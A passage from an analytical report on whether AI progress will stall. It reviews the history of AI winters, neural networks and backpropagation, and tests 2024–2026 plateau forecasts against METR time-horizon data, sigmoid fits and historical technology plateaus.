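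Doug Lenat started Cyc in the 1980s to try to fix the problem by writing down common sense. He estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the system could learn the rest by reading. Cyc now has 30 million rules, but it never reached that point.

DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing funding towards fast computers for problems such as weather modelling. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without producing the intelligent computers it had promised.

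McDermott was wrong about government funding, at least at first. Federal AI spending was still rising in 1988, a year after the winter is supposed to have begun, so the companies failed first and the government cut back later. The DARPA budget line that included basic AI research fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, was lowest around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* (2024).

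Much AI work continued during the winters. Software companies kept selling rule-based automation under the name "business logic", and one 1997 estimate put the number of expert systems in use at more than 12,000. American patents related to AI rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, partly because the rules on patenting algorithms loosened. In South Korea, AI publications and funding both grew. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, combined published charts of AI's history and found that they show 1995 to 2010 as a winter. Yet research on the Semantic Web, an attempt to label web pages so that software could reason about them, boomed in the 2000s, though hardly anyone counted it as AI.

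| | 1970s | Late 1980s and after |
|---|---|---|
| Government money | Ended for American machine translation; much the same at leading American laboratories, with more conditions | Rose in the United States until at least 1988, then fell for basic research |
| Company revenue | Very little to lose | Lisp machine market collapsed; most expert-system firms closed or were sold |
| Reputation | Fell among funders | Fell widely; by 2010 books mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the peak |
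| Size of the field | SIGART nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978 | Conference attendance fell for about 13 years |
| Computing power | Kept growing | Kept growing |
| Methods that later mattered | Expert systems, statistical speech recognition | Bayesian networks, neural networks with several layers |

### Statistics, data and faster computers

The revival came largely from people who did not describe their work as AI. At IBM in the 1970s, Fred Jelinek's group stopped trying to teach computers grammar and treated speech recognition as a problem of probability. Given a recorded sound A, the program looked for the sequence of words W with the highest value of

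P(A | W) × P(W).

P(W) is the probability that someone would say those words in that order. The group estimated it by counting how often words followed one another in a very large body of text. P(A | W) is the probability that those words would produce that sound. The calculation doesn't require the program to understand the sentence. The hard part was finding enough text to count, but IBM happened to have 100 million words of legal documents in machine-readable form from defending itself against an antitrust case.

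The statistical approach to speech recognition was right, but computers were too slow for it. By 1984 IBM's system could handle a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe took all night to process a sentence. James and Janet Baker had used similar statistics at Carnegie Mellon, in the speech programme that DARPA later wrote off, and then at IBM. Their program there had a smaller vocabulary and needed about an hour per sentence. In 1997 their own company sold software that transcribed continuous speech on a home computer. If a sentence takes five seconds to say, going from an hour per sentence to real time is a speedup of roughly 700 times in about twenty years. Much of it came from faster computers, which businesses and families were buying for other reasons.

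The rest of the field changed in the same way. In 1988 Judea Pearl published a book on Bayesian networks, which link beliefs together and update the probability of each as evidence comes in. Older systems had treated statements as either true or false. By about 1992 statistical methods were standard in language processing, and the textbook that most students used after 1995 gave these methods special attention. So while AI's funding and reputation were in a winter, researchers found the approach they still use, learning from large amounts of data.

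### The separate history of neural networks

Neural networks fell out of favour at different times from the rest of AI. The first well-known one was the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt built in the late 1950s to recognise images from a 400-pixel camera. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight learned in training, adds up the results, and switches on if the total is greater than a threshold.

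In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about what a single layer of weights cannot do. The standard example is "exclusive or", where the output should be on if exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights w₁ and w₂, that requires

- 0 ≤ θ, so that the output is off when both inputs are off;
- w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ, so that either input alone turns it on;
- w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ, so that both together leave it off.

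No weights can do this. The middle line means that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ. Since θ is not negative, the sum is also greater than θ, which contradicts the last line.

A second layer solves the problem. One intermediate unit can detect whether at least one input is on, another can detect whether both are, and the output unit switches on when it receives the first signal but not the second. But researchers had no generally accepted way to train such a network. A wrong answer could come from any of the weights along many paths.

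Backpropagation solves this in four steps.

1. Run an example through the network and measure the error E.
2. Work backwards from the output, using the chain rule of calculus, to find how much E would change if each weight changed slightly. This is ∂E/∂w.
3. Move each weight a small step η in the direction that reduces the error, so that w becomes w − η × ∂E/∂w.
4. Repeat with many examples.

Paul Werbos worked out backpropagation in the 1970s, but major funding for neural networks was hard to find until the mid-1980s, according to a 2021 copy of the Wikipedia article *AI winter*. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous in 1986.

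The timing for neural networks was almost the reverse of that for the field as a whole. They were barely respectable during the expert-system boom, and Elaine Rich dismissed them in two sentences in her 1983 AI textbook. The main conference on neural networks began in 1987, just as the rest of AI was running into trouble. Researchers with backgrounds in psychology, physics and electrical engineering did much of the work, so they depended less on AI's reputation.

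Banks were reading cheques with neural networks by the late 1990s, but even with a training method, the approach stayed marginal until the 2010s because it needed far more data and computing power than most researchers had. The change then came quickly. In 2009 Hinton and two students took a few months to match a speech system that Microsoft had been developing for more than a decade. In 2012 Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a network called AlexNet in an image-recognition contest, where it beat every rival by a wide margin. It ran on graphics processors, which had kept getting faster after clock speeds stopped rising.

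Twenty-six years passed between the 1986 paper on backpropagation and AlexNet in 2012. More money for AI in the 1990s might have shortened the gap, but probably not by much, since nobody could have bought the computers or labelled images available in 2012. A forecaster trying to predict the end of a stall should therefore pay attention to methods that already work on small problems and improve with more computing power, even if they are unfashionable.

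### Six years or twenty-five?

The length of an AI winter depends on what stopped.

| What stopped | From | Until | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a whole, usual account | 1974 | 1980 | 6 |
| AI as a whole, usual account | 1987 | 1993 | 6 |
| AI as a whole, Haigh's account | Late 1980s | About 2010 | About 20 |
| Growth in conference attendance beyond the 1986 peak | 1986 | Early 2010s | About 25 |
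| American government funding for machine translation | 1966 | Mid-1980s | About 20 |
| Neural networks, until a famous training method | 1969 | 1986 | 17 |
| Neural networks, until they overtook other methods | 1969 | 2012 | 43 |

The usual, reassuring account of AI winters as a regular cycle, with recovery after about six years, is probably wrong. Without the 1970s, only one general winter remains, which is too few to establish a cycle. Six years is also too short by any measure of the field's size or reputation, and some accounts now extend the second winter to 2000.

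AI kept improving during these twenty-five years. Speech recognition got better throughout, and an IBM computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. The winters are therefore poor support for a scenario like the OECD's Progress Stalls, in which AI's abilities level off. They are better evidence of how long investors and the public can stay away from a technology after it disappoints them.

### Could the money disappear again?

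Haigh gives three reasons why AI used to be so exposed to changes in funding: a few laboratories did most of the work, they needed expensive computers, and they had almost nothing to sell. The leading developers in 2026 are still few and their computers are far more expensive, but they have a great deal to sell.

AI spending is enormous and comes from a small group of companies. Senator puts corporate investment in AI at $252 billion in 2024, compared with $1 billion for expert systems in 1985, or about $3 billion in 2024 prices. Spending has grown a lot since. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan as much as $740 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026). Those four and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, including some unrelated items, according to *Big Tech has now committed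 more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026). The same article reports that the boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, which means they spend more than their businesses bring in and rely more on savings and lenders. A handful of boards and their creditors could now change the terms of AI funding, much as one agency could for the leading US laboratories in the 1970s.

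Promises again exceed results, but the results are much better than before. When Simon made his forecast, AI programs could do very little outside a laboratory, and in the 1980s a single system at DEC served as the example for a whole industry. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Google's Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (PPC Land, October 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that the company would end the year with annualized revenue above $20 billion. By comparison, the whole North American market for expert systems was worth about $250 million in 1997.

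The evidence on business customers is less clear. Senator reports that 78% of organisations use AI for at least one task, but also cites a 2025 finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Companies in the 1980s also began with enthusiasm and then found that their systems did only a small part of the job. Language models have one clear advantage over those systems, which is that they learn from data, so nobody has to write their knowledge down rule by rule.

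In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025), Haigh warns that investors will "surely be disappointed" even if AI lives up to its promises, as investors in railways and the internet often were. Haigh also thought that language models only imitate reasoning, which is hard to maintain given the mathematics AI has done since. But the warning doesn't depend on that view, because a useful product can still earn too little to pay for a single year's $740 billion of construction.

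Senator distinguishes three ways for a boom to end: disillusionment, in which customers and funders give up on the technology; realism, in which spending settles as people learn what the technology is good for; and "explosion", in which the technology justifies the excitement. Disillusionment on the scale of the late 1980s looks unlikely, because too many people already use AI and would notice if it stopped being useful. A sharp fall in investment is much easier to imagine, and it could happen while the number of users kept rising.

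Such a fall would probably damage progress more than the earlier winters did. In the 1990s computers kept getting faster without demand from AI, and a professor with a few students could test the most important ideas. Now spending on AI funds much of the development of the fastest chips, and only a company with billions of dollars can train a leading model. Existing data centres would keep running, and researchers would still find better algorithms. But the growth in computing power that has driven AI since 2010 would slow, and for the first time a shortage of money could stop the best systems from improving.

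## Plateaus announced for AI between 2024 and 2026

Since 2024, several forecasters and critics have suggested that AI was about to plateau or already had. Most AI scenarios can't be checked until 2030, but enough time has passed to compare these forecasts with what happened.

### The argument of mid-2024

One sceptical argument from mid-2024 used airliner speeds and processor clock speeds as precedents. According to this argument, both had risen for decades until manufacturers stopped pursuing further increases for business reasons, and nobody could have predicted that decision from the trend line. By the same reasoning, AI scaling might continue for another hundredfold increase or might already be over.

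The argument also had more specific grounds. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's size and training to its performance, predict only how well it will guess the next word, not which useful abilities it will gain. Developers had already used most of the text that was easy to get. YouTube held about 150 billion minutes of video, but its usable speech amounted to much less than the 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) Meta had used to train its Llama 3 model. Text written by AI could fill particular gaps but probably could not replace human writing in bulk. Customers also wanted cheaper models, and GPT-4o was at least as good as GPT-4 at a quarter of the price.

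The point about cost held up well for about a year. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model, and charged $150 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-4o. Hobbs and colleagues report that users of LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two models, did not prefer GPT-4.5 to an updated GPT-4o.

Another part of the argument was that language models probably learn only the kinds of task found in their training data, because they did badly on tests of unfamiliar problems. Later results count against this view. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a 2026 model, reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of that kind, and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The argument's prediction that scaling alone would almost certainly not produce human-level AI remains untested, because developers did not rely on scaling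 alone.

### Disappointing models and what followed

In late 2024, journalists reported that new models were improving less than their developers had hoped. Hobbs and colleagues cite accounts from people who helped develop GPT-4.5, which suggest the same. GPT-5 also disappointed users in August 2025. LMArena users did not prefer it to older models, and many people disliked its reserved tone.

GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4o at harder tasks, though someone who used a chatbot for recipes and emails would have had little reason to notice. It scored 99.6% on a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, compared with 42% for GPT-4o. Its time horizon at an 80% success rate was 26 minutes, up from 2 minutes for GPT-4o fifteen months earlier, a doubling every four months.

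GPT-5 prompted one cautious forecast that came true, and it held up much better than the claims that progress had halted. In a discussion on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a commenter doubted that any model released that year would have eight times GPT-5's time horizon, as one fast forecast required. By the end of December, the longest horizon METR had published was about twice GPT-5's.

The reports of 2024 can now be compared with OpenAI's own records. In November 2026 the company published the log-perplexity of its models after pretraining, before any training in reasoning. This is the average surprise at each token of a text the model has not seen:

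log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it),

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower figure is better. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepted that the figures would help competitors but wanted developers to have a shared basis for safety limits.

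Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then roughly seven times as fast from February 2026, at about 0.156 a year.

The people who were disappointed in 2024 were therefore right that pretraining at OpenAI was improving slowly, though it never stopped improving. They were wrong about what this meant for AI as a whole, because OpenAI had already released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss (another name for log-perplexity) but capability scores of 127 and 149. The stories about a plateau appeared at about the time progress sped up. A late entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still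 being updated in 2026, says the best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024.

Pretraining then sped up as well. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the new figures as confirmation that the method still works. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved its problems around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. If so, the steep fall is partly a one-time catch-up and should not continue at the same rate. But this explanation doesn't support the plateau forecasts either, because it means one company's difficulties caused the slow years, rather than a limit on the method.

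The figures are limited because they come from one company and measure predictions of its own code. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) includes a curve for Anthropic's models that also falls over time. However, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that broader capability indexes show no matching break in trend. METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how much models gain from writing longer outputs.

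### The OECD's ceiling of four hours

The OECD paper's Progress Stalls scenario includes a number that can be checked. In 2030, the best AI systems would have a 50% time horizon of about four hours on software tasks. Hobbs and colleagues reached this by taking the longest horizon then measured, GPT-5's 137 minutes, and doubling it. That gives 274 minutes, or a little over four and a half hours, which the paper rounds down. (Elsewhere the paper gives GPT-5's horizon as 217 minutes, apparently a misreading of METR's "2 hours and 17 minutes", but the slip didn't affect the ceiling.)

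The doubling was an assumption, with no theory of what would stop progress at that level. Hobbs and colleagues note that AI would get there in about six months if the trend continued, so the scenario for 2030 allowed for no more progress than that. They used the same method for six other kinds of task, with figures from *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), in which METR warns that many of the data are less robust than those for software.

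| Model | When reported | 50% time horizon, software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers. By that figure, AI had passed the ceiling about two months before the OECD paper came out, though only slightly and well within measurement error. Opus 4.6 was clearly over, since even the low end of its 95% confidence interval, which Cotra (2026) gives as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, is above the ceiling.

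Cotra expected rapid growth to continue, but her forecast was still too low. In January 2026 she predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. A model reached 12 hours within weeks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a time horizon of one working week for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

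Recent horizons are much less certain than earlier ones. In May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that they are "getting harder to measure". *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A 40-hour week divided by 2.3 is still 17 hours, about four times the OECD's ceiling.

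Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons up to early 2025 came from crossing this easier range, but the growth since then did not.

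AI progress could still stall before 2030, but the scenario assumes a stall at four-hour software tasks, which is out of date. A government that relied on that assumption would be planning for systems weaker than those already on sale.

### A sigmoid fitted to time horizons

The most technical case for a plateau came in February 2026 from researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and its Wharton School. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) used METR's results for the 15 state-of-the-art models since 2019, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, which means exponential growth, and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months.

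Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid instead:

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here h is the horizon, d is the model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the curve's steepness and position. The best fit put the inflection point, where the curve is steepest, on 6 June 2025, which would mean progress had already begun to slow. The average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

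That comparison favours the sigmoid for two reasons, both of which the paper acknowledges. The sigmoid has an extra parameter, and it is fitted by minimising errors in the horizon itself, while METR's line is fitted by minimising errors in the logarithm. A curve that gives 8 minutes for a model whose true horizon is 4 is wrong by a factor of two but adds only 16 to the total squared error. A 10% error on GPT-5's 137 minutes adds 188. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the models of 2025 and very little on the six years of growth before them.

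The paper then splits ability into two parts:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning),

where "base" is what a model can do without training in reasoning, and each part follows its own sigmoid. The fit puts the inflection of base ability at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning at 6 June 2026. On this view AI had one burst of growth from scaling and another from reasoning, and a smooth exponential is an illusion created by the overlap.

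A theorem supports the idea. It multiplies k sigmoids whose inflection points are evenly spaced, α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα).

Before the first inflection, f grows like e^(kx). Between the first and the last it keeps growing, but more and more slowly in percentage terms. After the last it stays between a quarter of its maximum and the maximum. The reason is easy to see from the growth rate of f, which is

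[1 − σ(x − α)] + [1 − σ(x − 2α)] + … + [1 − σ(x − kα)].

Each technology adds about 1 to the growth rate before its inflection and about 0 afterwards. With three technologies the rate starts at 3, then falls to 2, 1 and 0.

In this formula the growth rate can only fall, but the growth of METR's horizons sped up, from doubling every seven months to doubling about every four. The two-part model that the paper fits allows for this, because the "1 +" lets reasoning contribute almost nothing at first and then add a burst of growth, but the theorem leaves that term out. The theorem also fixes the number of technologies, so the plateau follows from assuming that nobody will invent another. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that progress will level off without a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and that their curves can't be used to predict whether one is coming.

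There was already evidence against the simple sigmoid before the paper appeared. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, which was around June 2025. The best horizons then were 92 minutes for o3 and 110 for Grok 4, so the ceiling must be between three and four hours, and Opus 4.5 had already passed that. The two-part model remained plausible for longer because its forecasts were nearly the same as those of METR's exponential until July 2026. But even that exponential, which the paper considered too optimistic, was too low. A seven-month doubling time from GPT-5 implies a horizon of only about 10 hours by November 2026, a quarter of a working week.

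The blogger Scott Alexander made the failure famous in May 2026 with the Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, which shows the next model released landing far above the fitted curve. Alexander compares the paper to two other series of mistaken forecasts. United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters kept predicting the same for solar installations. Alexander accepts that every exponential ends, but says this seldom happens at the moment someone analyses it. He argues that anyone who predicts an end should therefore model its causes or fall back on a general rule about how long trends last.

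Alexander chose these examples because they failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. The semiconductor industry made the opposite mistake with its clock speed forecasts. Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and presented their curve to show that such forecasts are fragile, as their own turned out to be.

### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

The fragility comes from the shape of the curve. Long before its midpoint t₀, a logistic curve with ceiling L and initial growth rate k is nearly equal to the exponential L × e^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing one by the other gives

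logistic ÷ exponential = 1 / (1 + e^(k(t − t₀))).

The exponential grows 2.7-fold in one time constant, 1/k. Three time constants before the midpoint, the ratio of the logistic curve to the exponential is 1 / (1 + e^(−3)), or 0.953, so the logistic curve is only about 5% lower. The table applies this to a horizon that initially doubles every 3.6 months, which gives a time constant of 5.2 months.

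| Time constants before the midpoint | Months before the midpoint | Shortfall below the exponential | Current doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 | 0.7% | 3.6 months |
| 3 | 16 | 4.7% | 3.8 months |
| 2 | 10 | 12% | 4.1 months |
| 1 | 5 | 27% | 4.9 months |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 7.2 months |

The curve always falls below the exponential by the share of the ceiling it has reached. If today's horizon is 40 hours, a ceiling of 400 hours (ten working weeks) would put it 10% below the exponential, and a ceiling of 4,000 hours (about two working years) would put it 1% below. The difference between these ceilings matters greatly to anyone whose job is at stake, but a forecaster would have to measure the horizon to within a few per cent to tell which one applies. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

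METR gives much the same reason for not fitting a logistic curve. When the data cover only the left side of the curve, small changes in them produce "wildly different asymptotes". A forecaster could do better by watching for longer doubling times, but in the table these stay close to normal until less than a year before the midpoint, after which only one more doubling remains.

The recent results rule out a ceiling of a few hours. By the same arithmetic, they provide almost no evidence about whether there is a ceiling of several months, so they don't prove that no ceiling is near.

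### The failed dates and the surviving warning

A real plateau also does not have to look like a sigmoid. Clock speeds stayed on trend until 2003 and then stopped rising within about a year. Even with the fitting methods of 2026, an analyst in 2002 would have found no sign of slowing in the speeds. The evidence was in the inputs, because chips were nearing the limit of how much power they could use.

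The 2024 claim that a trend line contains no warning of a sudden stop is therefore still correct, despite the growth since then. The predictions that gave a date or a level failed: scaling perhaps already over in 2024, four-hour software tasks in 2030, and an inflection in June 2025. None was based on measuring an input that was close to running out. The reports about GPT-4.5 came closest because they concerned pretraining, but they didn't account for the substitute that was already on sale.

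Some forecasts of only a slowdown do identify a limiting input. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once training for reasoning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow faster than the total. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

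### Benchmarks and the workplace

The main dispute now is whether benchmarks measure useful work at all. Forecasters rely heavily on time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's time-horizon test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs."

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark horizons with what OpenAI and Google report about AI's work inside their own companies. Naam converts each model's ECI score into an estimated METR horizon at 80% success. For the same models, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model of any company on 1 September 2026, Naam's estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam adds that OpenAI's internal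 horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

One of the three objections Naam considers is that ECI may be the wrong measure, and the benchmark side of the comparison is indeed a conversion, not a direct test. Another is that Anthropic, which has published less, may simply be far ahead. That could help explain the 133-fold gap for the best model, but not the 33-fold gap when the models are the same.

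The third objection is that some tasks are impossible, which matters most when the required success rate is high. If nobody could complete 10% of the tasks that staff give an AI, it has to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If 20% are impossible, it has to succeed at every possible one, so the measured horizon becomes very short however capable the AI is. This affects METR's tasks much less because they are well specified and have clear criteria for success.

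The gap is smaller at 50% success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests an internal 50% horizon of two or three hours, perhaps a fifteenth of the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra. A single horizon also hides differences between kinds of work. The agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

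METR's definitions account for part of the gap. Its task lengths are the time a capable person new to the project, such as a contractor, would need, while a company's own staff already know the code and would finish faster. METR also found that AI does worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

Other tests support Naam's basic point. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist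 Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

Workplace horizons can be much shorter than benchmark horizons and still be growing, however, so the gap alone does not show a plateau. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if workplace horizons grew as fast as benchmark horizons, they would trail by about eighteen months. OpenAI's figure doubled from 23% in March to 46%. Naam's claim that the gap is widening would matter more, because it would mean the benchmarks overstate the speed of progress as well as its level, but four months of data from one company are not enough to establish it.

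The nearest thing to a stall in the current evidence is therefore uneven progress, with rapid gains where a program can check the answer and much weaker results where someone has to use judgement. The OECD paper describes something similar in "AI as a Narrow Tool", a variant of its stall scenario, but AI has already advanced much further in the narrow areas than it does in that variant.

### Limits to scaling in late 2026

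Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel to assess the field every five years. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel's assessment of 10 November credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years. The panel also says that new, high-quality data for scaling is now in short supply and that computing power for leading models costs too much. It expects a change of method rather than a halt, with better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason driving the next phase.

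OpenAI's log-perplexity figures came out within two weeks and showed pretraining improving faster than at any time since 2022. They are evidence against the idea that pretraining had little room left to improve, although better algorithms may have produced much of the gain. The figures show when each model appeared but not what it cost to train, so they can't be used to assess the panel's point about cost. The panel also found that AI's benefits don't yet show up in economic statistics or company returns, and concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way". If that continues, developers could stop building larger models while loss is still falling.

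## How long plateaus last and how they end

A forecaster who has no theory of what might stop AI progress can still look at how long other technologies plateaued. A single case isn't enough, because plateaus vary widely in length. Airliner speed has been flat for more than sixty years, while other measures have recovered in five. The closest thing to a count of past plateaus is *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), a short study by Jeffrey Heninger for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. It covers 11 series of measurements, all but one spanning at least fifty years. They contain 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 21 years on average.

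| Measure | Data cover | Start of each plateau (length in years) |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel efficiency of farm tractors | 1920–1970 | 1940 (30, unfinished) |
| Pulling force of locomotives | 1904–1967 | 1955 (10) |
| Efficiency of steam power plants | 1920–1970 | 1933 (5), 1943 (5), 1960 (10, unfinished) |
| Greatest altitude reached by a person | 1920–2023 | 1935 (16), 1970 (53, unfinished) |
| Land speed record | 1898–1997 | 1909 (12), 1939 (24), 1970 (27) |
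| Tallest structure | 1950–2020 | 1963 (46) |
| Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 1910–2020 | 1988 (27) |
| Energy of particle accelerators | 1930–2010 | 1935 (5), 1960 (20), both only slowdowns |
| Brightest artificial light | 1936–2010 | 1943 (17), 1976 (19) |
| Capacity of fibre-optic cables, times distance | 1975–2000 | 1985 (5) |
| Longest bridge span | 1900–2020 | 1937 (45) |

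The lengths total 376 years, with an average of 20.9 years and a median of 18. Accelerator energies kept rising after 1935 and 1960, though more slowly, so those two entries are not plateaus. Without them, the average is 21.9 years and the median is still 18.

These figures are rough because Heninger judged the charts by eye, without statistical tests. A two-year pause would not stand out in a century of data, and the shortest plateau in the table lasts five years, so a stall as short as the one in the OECD scenario would probably have been missed. Most of the series also track records, which stay flat until someone breaks them. For example, a bridge can hold the length record for decades because nobody needs a longer one.

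The plateaus are not independent either. Eight of the 18 began between 1933 and 1943, several of them because of the Second World War, which AI Impacts notes changed research priorities.

Unfinished plateaus, like that of the tractors, bias the figures the other way. Statisticians handle such cases with the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which gives the share S of plateaus that last longer than t years:

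S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

The formula has one bracket for each length, up to t, at which a plateau ended. In each bracket, n is the number of plateaus known to have lasted at least that long, and d is the number that ended at that length. Three of the 16 true plateaus ended after 5 years, so the first bracket is 13/16, or 81%. An unfinished plateau counts in n until its data run out. The median is 24 years if the locomotive plateau was unfinished and 19 if it had ended. It is unclear from the study which is right, and the sample is so small that this one entry changes the median by five years.

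### What ends a plateau

One explanation on AI Impacts' list comes from Devendra Sahal's 1981 book *Patterns of Technological Innovation*. Engineers usually work within what Sahal called a technological guidepost, a basic design whose essentials stay fixed while they add many small improvements. Progress stops when they have built the best version the design allows, and resumes when someone introduces a new basic design.

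The record for artificial light had been flat for 17 years when the laser arrived in 1960. Lasers raised it by ten orders of magnitude over the next 16 years, and then it stalled again for 19 years. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post on failed sigmoids describes the airspeed record similarly, as a series of engine types that each improved up to a limit before a better one took over.

Sahal's idea explains how a plateau ends but not when. It is also hard to apply in advance, because a design looks exhausted only after people have failed to improve it for some time. A new design may also fail, as drug companies found when they turned from soil screening to bacterial genes.

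AI Impacts also lists causes of plateaus other than an exhausted design: physical limits, regulation, limits on how large a system can usefully be, shifts in research spending, and changes in prices. If fuel gets cheaper, for example, farmers have less reason to pay for an efficient tractor, and manufacturers may stop improving efficiency even though they know how.

The longest plateau in the table ended without a new basic design. On 6 April 2026, the four astronauts of Artemis II broke the record for human distance from Earth, 248,655 miles, set by the crew of Apollo 13 in 1970 (NASA, 2026). NASA expected them to reach about 252,756 miles, less than 2% farther. Both crews flew round the Moon in a capsule launched by a very large rocket. The record stood for 56 years mainly because governments stopped paying for such flights, and it was broken when they started again.

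### Lindy's law

Alexander suggests Lindy's law for people who know nothing about what drives a trend. It holds that a process will continue, on average, for about as long as it has already lasted. Someone who knows only that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago can reasonably expect another eruption soon, but if it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour would be extremely unlikely.

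Alexander dates the era of AI scaling from 2019, so the trend is seven years old and should last about another seven. It has a 22% chance of ending within two years.

1. Suppose that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.
2. If the trend ends exactly two years from now, it will have lasted nine years, of which seven, or 7/9, have passed. If it ends sooner, the share is higher.
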